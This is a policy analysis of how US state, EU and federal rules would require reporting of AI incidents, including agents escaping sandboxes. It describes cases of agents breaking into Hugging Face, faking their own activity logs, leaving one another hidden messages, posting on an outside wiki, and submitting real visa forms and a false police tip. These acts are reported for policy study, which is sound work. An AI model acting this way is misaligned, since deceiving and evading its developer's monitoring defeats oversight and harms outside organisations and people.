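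A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

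The bill's harm requirement was a deliberate compromise. According to the committee's analysis, legislators weakened earlier versions of the bill to satisfy opponents. They limited some of the categories to events that actually cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

### Deadlines, contents and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

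The text of the statute, which CounselStack reproduces, applies the 24-hour rule only to critical safety incidents, though Fischer and Presta describe the rule as covering any accident that poses such a risk. If thieves copied a model's weights and threatened to use the model against a hospital, the theft wouldn't be a critical safety incident until somebody died or was injured. Until then, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to tell anyone, though the developer would presumably call the police.

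The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page that links to the state's reporting portal, invites confidential reports from both developers and members of the public. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. The victim of an intrusion could therefore file a report, but would struggle to explain why the incident qualified without knowing what the developer's model had done.

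These reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. From 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary with anonymised figures. If it keeps its current reading of the law, the first summary may show few or no incidents, even though AI agents broke into several companies in the year it covers.

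The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face that penalty.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. An escape during testing might appear in such a summary, but perhaps months afterward, and only if the developer had judged it relevant to catastrophic risk.

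### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027, so neither applied to the incidents of 2026. According to Fischer and Presta, the two laws shorten the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and use essentially the same definition. Arnold and Llerena call the three definitions identical.

The shorter deadline will matter if, for example, stolen weights lead to an injury. It will make little difference to an incident that doesn't meet the definition, because a developer with nothing to report in California will usually have nothing to report in the other two states. For incidents of deception, three days is not long to establish whether a model hid its actions, so a cautious developer might have to report a suspicion and correct it later.

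### A dangerous jailbreak that nobody has used

In the jailbreak test case, a user gets a public chatbot to give accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, although its developer trained it to refuse such requests. The user hasn't accessed or changed the model's weights, and nobody is hurt. The deception category doesn't apply either, because it covers only a model that deceives its developer, and here the user deceived the model. The developer therefore has no duty to report, even if it knows the user has working instructions.

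A developer may not have to report a jailbreak even after an attacker uses it to kill three people, because that death toll is well below the catastrophic threshold. The state could argue that a jailbroken model is out of its developer's control, in which case a single death would require a report, but "loss of control" more naturally describes a model acting by itself.

If an attack killed 60 people, the developer would have to report it under SB 53 within 15 days, unless it could show that much the same information was publicly available from a source other than an AI model, such as a chemistry textbook. The law excludes such information from its definition of catastrophic risk.

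The three state laws do not distinguish a jailbreak that produces a rude poem from one that produces help with a nerve agent until many people are dead or injured. A state office could do little with a report of every trivial jailbreak, but lawmakers could set a threshold that does not depend on casualties, for example by requiring a report when a jailbreak yields expert-level help with one of the weapons that SB 53 already lists.

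### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

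"Serious incident" has the same meaning as in Article 73, so one death is enough, even if the model led to it only indirectly. If an attacker used the jailbroken chatbot's instructions to kill three people, the provider would probably have to report to the AI Office, but under the more likely reading of SB 53 it wouldn't have to report. The EU rule doesn't require a report before anyone uses the instructions either.

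The definition is open to argument. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act defines many of its terms vaguely or not at all, and that companies have criticised it for this. "Without undue delay" is also vague. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines by type of event. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives two of these deadlines, five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the full code.

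In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, with guidance on what it expects them to contain. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

The Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, that would be $900 million, compared with at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. The Commission can also punish a company for supplying incomplete information. Both the Hugging Face breach and the use of the wiki happened before August, and OpenAI would surely raise that in its defence if the Commission tried to fine it for reporting them late.

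Article 55 could also cover the test case in which a general chatbot's advice to a man with chest pain leads to serious injury. Article 73 doesn't apply, because the chatbot isn't a high-risk system. But if the chatbot runs on one of the most powerful models, the man's heart attack could count as serious harm to health under Article 55, and a provider that has signed the code would have 15 days to report it. SB 53 would not require a report, because the developer had not lost control of anything and only one person was hurt.

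### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

Three of California's four categories plainly don't apply to the Hugging Face breach, since they require an injury or a catastrophe. In July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether the breach met each element of the remaining category. Evidence that has emerged since then strengthens the case for treating the breach as reportable.

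The law's first requirement is that a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". In July the public couldn't tell whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. In late August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is deceptive on almost any definition. A lawyer might argue that deception requires intent and that a model has none, but then no model could ever meet the requirement.

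The deception must also have served to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer, which is probably the easiest element to satisfy. The agents defeated a control when they got out of the isolated environment, without internet access, where OpenAI had confined them. The false log entries would also have made monitoring less reliable.

The next element is that the model must deceive the developer outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If testers give a model a fake chance to switch off its own monitoring, to see whether it will, and it does, the developer has nothing to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local similarly describes the duty as limited to events outside an evaluation. Both describe the exclusion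 too broadly. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack an assigned target. As Arnold and Llerena point out, nothing suggests that it designed the test to find out whether the models would attack a real company, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

The remaining requirement is that the model acted "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy because the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of an event with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

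There is a decent argument on the other side. SB 53 lists three kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk, and the agents did two of them. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. They also did so on a large scale. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board they were using and some 700 joined the attack. Under the law, the deception must demonstrate an increased risk, but it doesn't have to cause damage. An attack on an AI company that takes only a few days to repair can still show that a similar attack on a hospital network has become more likely.

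The law doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. The risk had clearly grown compared with what OpenAI believed before the test, when it expected its isolated environment to hold, but it may have grown very little compared with what similar models could already do elsewhere. Judging by the evidence now public, OpenAI could have filed a report under this category without stretching the law, but its lawyers could also have defended a decision not to file.

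It is also unclear when the 15 days would have started. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) notes that OpenAI says it learned of the breach only after Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Counting from that date, the 15 days would have ended on 31 July, and the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow would have ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI told the public. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. If a developer "discovers" an incident of this kind only when it establishes that a model deceived it, the deadline could have fallen in August or later.

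### What California's officials said

In Cal OES's view, OpenAI had nothing to report. Jonathan Snow, the office's deputy director for homeland security, told a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood Research had not yet published their findings about the logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident. That is true, but few cybersecurity incidents involve an AI model attacking another company without instructions. In the remarks Mission Local quotes, neither official explained which element was missing.

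Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a requirement for yearly outside audits. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

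OpenAI could still face consequences under state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which must explain how the developers manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach. He could examine whether OpenAI followed its framework even if he had not proved that the breach was a critical safety incident.

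### Did EU law require OpenAI to report the breach?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Commentators dispute whether it had to, partly because they disagree on whether Article 55 covers the models and whether the breach was a serious incident.

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this probably puts the breach outside the reporting duty, because the evaluation was internal and the model unreleased. He adds that Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. The most demanding tests take place before release, so on his reading the duty does not apply during the period when a developer first finds out what its model can do.

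But OpenAI's agents ran on more than one model. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, has been released in Europe and that its provider has to report serious incidents. An exemption for testing before release is hard to apply to a model already on sale. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released, which is probably its best reply. The reporting duty could therefore depend on how much the released model contributed, which OpenAI is the company to know.

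The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this was "not enough for legal certainty" and called on the Commission to clarify the exemption. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The text partly supports him, because the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But lawmakers presumably meant tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep this one inside.

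The breach doesn't fit the definition of a serious incident very well. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure is known to have failed, and a few compromised servers probably don't amount to serious harm to property. An infringement of data protection rules might qualify, but it was still unclear in July whether the agents had taken any customer data. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. The code of practice also treats such breaches as serious incidents and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. OpenAI signed the code, so it would struggle to argue that a breach of this kind can never be a serious incident.

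The summary of Bastians and Herbosch's article says that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, and that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the article for a different conclusion, that the definition arguably wouldn't cover the breach.

Their conclusion seems right on both counts. A released model took part in the Hugging Face breach, and both the Commission and the code OpenAI had signed treat cybersecurity breaches as serious. A developer would have a much better argument for not reporting a breach if its unreleased model broke into another company without help from a released one, particularly if the developer had not signed the code.

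### The German wiki

The agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on the wiki over about two months. The Next Web reports that outside researchers found the posts, which existing monitoring had missed. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. Reuters had established that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

SB 53 didn't cover this incident either, according to Mission Local. Writing to one another on an abandoned wiki is much weaker evidence of a catastrophic risk than breaking into a company, and there is no public evidence that the agents faked anything there. They could still be said to have been getting around a control if they used an outside website because their own environment kept them apart.

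The incident fits EU law's definition of serious harm even less well than the Hugging Face breach does. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable damage. If taking over somebody else's website counts as a cybersecurity breach, the code's five-day deadline would run from when OpenAI became aware of the takeover. If it doesn't, no deadline in the code clearly applies. As with the Hugging Face breach, it is also unclear whether the agents ran on a released model, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has addressed this in public.

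Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, relaying Reuters, says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI did not report it. A direct confirmation from the Commission is the better evidence. But Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". He said incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

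Euractiv also describes an incident that OpenAI had not formally reported by mid-September. Independent researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. That is plausible, but if OpenAI's account is accurate, there may have been nothing serious to report.

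### The AI Office's response

After OpenAI's report, the AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that its first requests to providers of advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the inquiry raised the open question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing at all.

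By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. They also said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

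If the Commission takes that course, it might not have to decide whether the Hugging Face breach was a serious incident. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce the risks of their models, and the Commission could argue that a company whose agents escaped had not done so. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lawyers would still rely on the research exemption. A decision on the exemption would also affect the reporting duty, because both duties depend on whether the Act applies to a model under test.

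Accounts differ on how far the Commission's powers extend. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict a model's access to the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. Four days later, Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is not known to have tried any of these measures.

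### The agent on another organisation's server

In the remaining test case, an agent under test enters another organisation's server but reads no personal data. Nothing in the invented facts suggests that the agent deceived its developer, so California's law doesn't require a report, and neither will the laws in New York and Illinois. If the agent had altered its logs to hide the intrusion, the developer would at least have to consider the deception category. It would then face the same argument about catastrophic risk as OpenAI, but one agent entering one server is weaker evidence of that risk than 700 agents attacking a company together.

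In the EU, whether the intrusion must be reported depends mainly on which model the agent runs on. If it is a powerful model already on sale in Europe and its provider has signed the code of practice, the provider should treat the intrusion as a cybersecurity breach and report it within five days. A provider that hasn't signed could argue that an intrusion without measurable damage isn't serious. If the model has never been on the market, the provider can also rely on the research exemption, and its duty to report is doubtful at best.

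An unreleased model that breaks into a stranger's server, as in this case, can fall outside both the American and European laws, for different reasons. SB 53 applies to a frontier model from the start of training, and the reporting form includes a question about internal use, but the law's thresholds are too high for the intrusion to count. The EU's rule has a lower threshold, especially for companies that have signed the code, but it may not apply until the model is on the market.

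Each gap has a fairly simple remedy. California could change one line of its definition to make a loss of control reportable even when nobody is injured. For the EU, Küsters proposes that the Commission and the AI Office explain, either in the code of practice or in guidance on Article 55, how companies should report serious incidents that occur during testing before release. Guidance would be quicker than amending the Act, but it would not be binding, and a company could still cite the research exemption to avoid reporting.

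## Near misses, late discovery and US federal reporting plans

Even if California required developers to report every loss of control, its officials would hear only about the ones developers notice. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several incidents that had hurt nobody, most of which it had found late. These incidents raise the questions of whether the law should require a report when no outsider is harmed, and what a reporting deadline can achieve before anyone knows about the incident.

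### The visa forms and the police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The models ran commands on servers by exploiting basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it reported in July and September. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

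In one case, the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications for nonimmigrant visas, one in May and nineteen in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

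The dates are a good reason to pay attention to harmless events. The one incomplete application in May was trivial, but it showed that the model would look for a live government site when its practice site was down. If Anthropic had noticed and fixed the problem then, the nineteen applications in August would probably not have happened.

In the other case, which involved the police, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, with a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*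 (2026) quotes the company as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions".

The tip was marked as spam and no detective investigated it, which was largely luck. A more convincing tip could have taken up days of detectives' time or drawn an innocent person into a murder case. Police responded that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

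### Three clocks

Hoefer uses the police tip to distinguish when an incident happened, when the company found it, and when the company told those affected. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

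The effect of a reporting deadline therefore depends on when the reporting period starts. Anthropic's exact detection date is not public, so the table uses two possible dates in late September.

| Deadline starts when | 72 hours end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|
| The model sends the tip, 18 July | 21 July | 2 August |
| Anthropic finds it, if on 25 September | 28 September | 10 October |
| Anthropic finds it, if on 30 September | 3 October | 15 October |

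If the 15 days had started at discovery, Anthropic would have met the deadline whether it found the tip on 25 or 30 September. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline if it found the tip on the 25th, but might have met one if it found the tip on the 30th. With the 72-hour deadline, the police would have heard the news perhaps a week earlier, after about ten weeks in which nobody at Anthropic knew.

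A reporting period that started with the event would have expired by 2 August at the latest, while Anthropic was still unaware of the tip. This rule is simple to apply and removes any advantage in not looking for incidents, but it punishes a company for missing a deadline it didn't know about. That is presumably why the GDPR's 72 hours run from awareness and California's 15 days from discovery.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have helped far more in the Medicare portal incident, because OpenAI knew about the intrusion for about a month before telling Australia.

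Neither deadline in the table applied to the tip, which was far from a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. Claude Haiku 4.5 may not even be a "frontier model" under that law because it is one of Anthropic's smaller models, though small models can still send forms to the police.

### Why developers find incidents late

Developers run far more tests than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet. The search, which followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach in July, found three break-ins. It missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling records for the research organisation METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January.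 A 72-hour reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have started about seven months after that break-in.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. One person spending a minute on each flagged record would need about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe.

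Anthropic published that result on 9 September and detected the police tip later the same month. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic regards it as less severe than a break-in, and the search may not have covered the records of the tip. But a company can search thoroughly for one kind of failure and still learn little about another.

Other developers have similar difficulties. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers now rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test because there is so much data. Many researchers at these companies think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If they are right, a duty to report known incidents would have revealed only a small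 part of the problem. The posts that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki were found by outsiders, not through OpenAI's monitoring.

### The federal guidance

A week after Anthropic's disclosures, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

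The guidance defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits or oversight. The visa applications fit this definition because Anthropic had told the model to use a practice form. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

The police tip is harder to classify. The better view is that the model exceeded its limits, because the definition also covers implicit limits, and no reasonable tester would think it necessary to prohibit inventing evidence in a murder case. The guidance also lists unauthorised communication with outsiders as a possible control incident, alongside unauthorised payments and movements of physical machinery. One could still argue that the model stayed within its limits, since its instructions were to perform tasks on web pages and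 did not prohibit forms. The guidance advises developers to state clearly what an agent may and may not do, which would leave less room for this argument.

The agencies don't treat a prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. They distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. This distinction makes sense for investigators, who need to look for an attacker and the attacker's route after an injection but had no attacker to find after the visa applications. An event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company without being instructed to.

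Under the guidance, an agent that switches off its own monitoring inside a laboratory has caused a control incident, but a prompt injection that sends a customer file to a stranger is not one. NSA (2026) blurs this distinction in its press release on the guidance, which describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". That wording would include the prompt injection, because the user never intended it, and might exclude the laboratory case, because nothing outside the laboratory changed. Developers should follow the guidance rather than the press release.

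The agencies ask developers to do much more than notify the federal government. According to Hoefer's summary of the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, analyse the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before work resumes. In the case of the visa applications, these records could show whether the model recognised the State Department's site as real, and why no alarm went off in May. The logs also need protection from the agents, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs during the Hugging Face breach.

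These records would fill much of the gap that LaRoche identified in the state laws, but only at companies that choose to keep them. The guidance also leaves a common severity score to future work. Until one exists, each company will set its own criteria, and the agencies will struggle to compare near misses across companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the institute's future work should include evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

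### What the White House has demanded

The White House has used stronger language than the agencies. Hoefer recounts that after Anthropic's disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had created in early October, told developers to report incidents "immediately" and repair any damage without delay. According to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, the force also demanded cooperation with law enforcement and called the requirement "not optional".

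But a task force's announcement can't create a legal duty, and Fischer and Presta still found no clear federal duty almost two months later. It is also unclear whether "immediately" means a company must report a suspicion or may investigate first.

The government has other ways to pressure developers. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official on the task force, has threatened to use executive powers, including export controls, against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A company that sells its models abroad may therefore report an incident even though no statute requires it. It would have more difficulty knowing what to report than it would under a statute that defined reportable incidents.

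Michael is also designing the reporting process. Hoefer writes that the task force gave him the job at its first formal meeting, in mid-October, and that its interest extends to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. That scope is much broader than that of the guidance on control incidents. The task force does not appear to have published a finished process by early December, though by then it had urged agencies to be more lenient with companies that report.

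The task force has 120 days to produce its recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027. They will reportedly cover how companies report AI incidents, according to *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026).

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which seems to add little on reporting. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. An auditor may well discover an incident that the company missed, but hiring one does not commit the company to tell the government or the victim.

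### Bills in Congress

Congress could turn these demands into law. In September, Merken and Scarcella described a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Such a duty would apply even if no one was harmed.

Three broader proposals were before Congress in early December, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A developer's report would then go to a federal office that could act on it. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer might also have to report to California.

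Their reporting clauses could change before a vote, but their other powers would also affect how much the government hears about harmless events:

- The **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would have no required level of monitoring against which to judge a company that found an incident ten weeks late.
- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The regulator could ask about past incidents before approving it. But agents have escaped during internal tests, possibly long before anyone applies for approval.
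- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might see a near miss without waiting for the company to report it. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which gives them a reason to prevent incidents and also a reason to write guarded reports.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if the bill passed in early 2027, it would do little before the second half of 2028. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal that cites "a string of near misses", also proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Under the proposal, government agencies would write a common scale of AI hazards within six months and test it against real incidents. Lawmakers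 could use that scale to define which near misses are serious enough to report.

### The case against reporting near misses

The most practical objection is the volume of reports. The federal guidance tells developers to expect that agents will "frequently" find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. If one in 10,000 of the 481 million records Anthropic searched contained a near miss, that company alone would file 48,100 reports. Most would describe an agent that tried a blocked web address and gave up, and reviewing all the reports at 15 minutes each would occupy six officials for a year.

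A near miss is also hard to define. If a firewall blocks an agent that tries to reach the internet, one company may record a near miss because a small error in the firewall's settings would have let the agent out. Another may say the firewall worked as designed. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" supports either answer. A regulator that received 5,000 reports from the first company and 12 from the second could not tell from those counts which had the safer agents.

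Perhaps the most serious objection is that a reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for failures. Anthropic chose to search its old records, and everything it found brought criticism and work. If every near miss in those records had also started a 72-hour reporting deadline, its lawyers would have had a reason to recommend a smaller search.

### Summaries and a duty to monitor

A developer could avoid most individual reports by reporting only serious control incidents one by one and summarising near misses every three months, with counts by type and a short account of the worst. California already requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. GovAI's recommendation to extend compulsory reporting to near misses would be much easier to carry out with periodic summaries. Summaries would also reveal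 trends, such as a fourfold increase in blocked web addresses after a new model arrives, whereas a single blocked address is rarely informative.

A regulator could define a few types of event instead of near misses in general, though this wouldn't completely solve the problem of definition. For example, it is easier to count cases where an agent sent data to an outside address that its operator had not approved than to count foreseeable risks.

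A duty to monitor would answer the objection about not looking. The law could require developers to record their agents' internet traffic during tests, keep the records for a fixed period and review them within, say, seven days. The reporting period would start when the company found an incident or when a competent review would have found it, whichever came first. For the police tip, the review would have been due by 25 July and a 72-hour notice by 28 July, about ten weeks before the police heard. The same review would probably have found the May visa application long before August.

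This would do far more than shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would. It would also be more expensive, and someone would have to define a competent review. People can't read millions of records, so AI monitors would do much of the work. Monitors can miss things, and agents may try to deceive them. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. A regulator could reasonably require human checks of a sample and regular tests of whether the monitors find a planted incident.

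Privacy is a weaker objection here than it would be for a public chatbot, because most internal tests don't contain customers' conversations. The developers also say they want better monitoring. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes using lessons from recent incidents to strengthen monitoring and incident response. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitors reliably catch behaviour of this kind. Until then, a model that can't load a practice form during a test shouldn't be able to reach the real form.

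The federal guidance asks developers to create channels for affected third parties to report control incidents. But the developer will often be the only one who can notice an incident, because third parties may not know that an AI agent was involved. The Philadelphia police, for example, could not have learned this from an anonymous tip.

### The jailbreak and the intruding agent

The jailbreak test case is not a control incident under the federal guidance, because the user directed the model to give the forbidden answer. It isn't a control near miss either, because it couldn't have become a control incident. The task force's process may be broader, because the task force is also interested in jailbreaks. If so, it needs a high threshold for individual reports. Successful jailbreaks of popular chatbots are so common that quarterly counts would usually be enough, but a jailbreak that produces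 expert-level help with a weapon should be reported promptly.

The agent that enters another organisation's server has probably caused a control incident, even though it read no personal data. This holds even if the developer told the agent to attack a practice target and exposed a real one through its own configuration error, because the guidance's examples include exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". The developer should tell the server's owner, notify the government and publish an account, though all three steps are voluntary.

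If the owner's firewall had stopped the agent, the event would still probably be a control incident rather than a near miss, because the agent had already left the area its operator had set for it. It would be a near miss only if the developer's own controls had stopped the agent from leaving the test environment. A law that used the federal definitions would therefore require a report of the blocked attack even if it excluded near misses. The owner might have seen only one more failed connection among thousands that day, but would learn from the developer that an AI agent had tried to get in.

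## What incident databases and older reporting systems show

A report of a blocked attack is useful only if somebody uses it to prevent another attack. No published study appears to have measured whether AI incident reports have this effect. The available evidence is indirect and comes from public databases of AI incidents, reporting systems in older industries, and research on identity theft in US states that passed breach-notification laws.

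### Who feeds the databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects public accounts of harm, or near harm, from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit an account, usually a news article, for review by staff and volunteer editors. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) counted 547 incidents in the database as of September 2023, drawn from 2,813 reports. By mid-November 2026, the newest entry was number 1828. According to Globaia, which curates its own list of AI failures, the Stanford AI Index found 362 incidents for 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022.

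Some of that growth reflects what the editors chose to look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 entries the database added between May and July 2026. After seeing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards, which produced a cluster of entries from one small country. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

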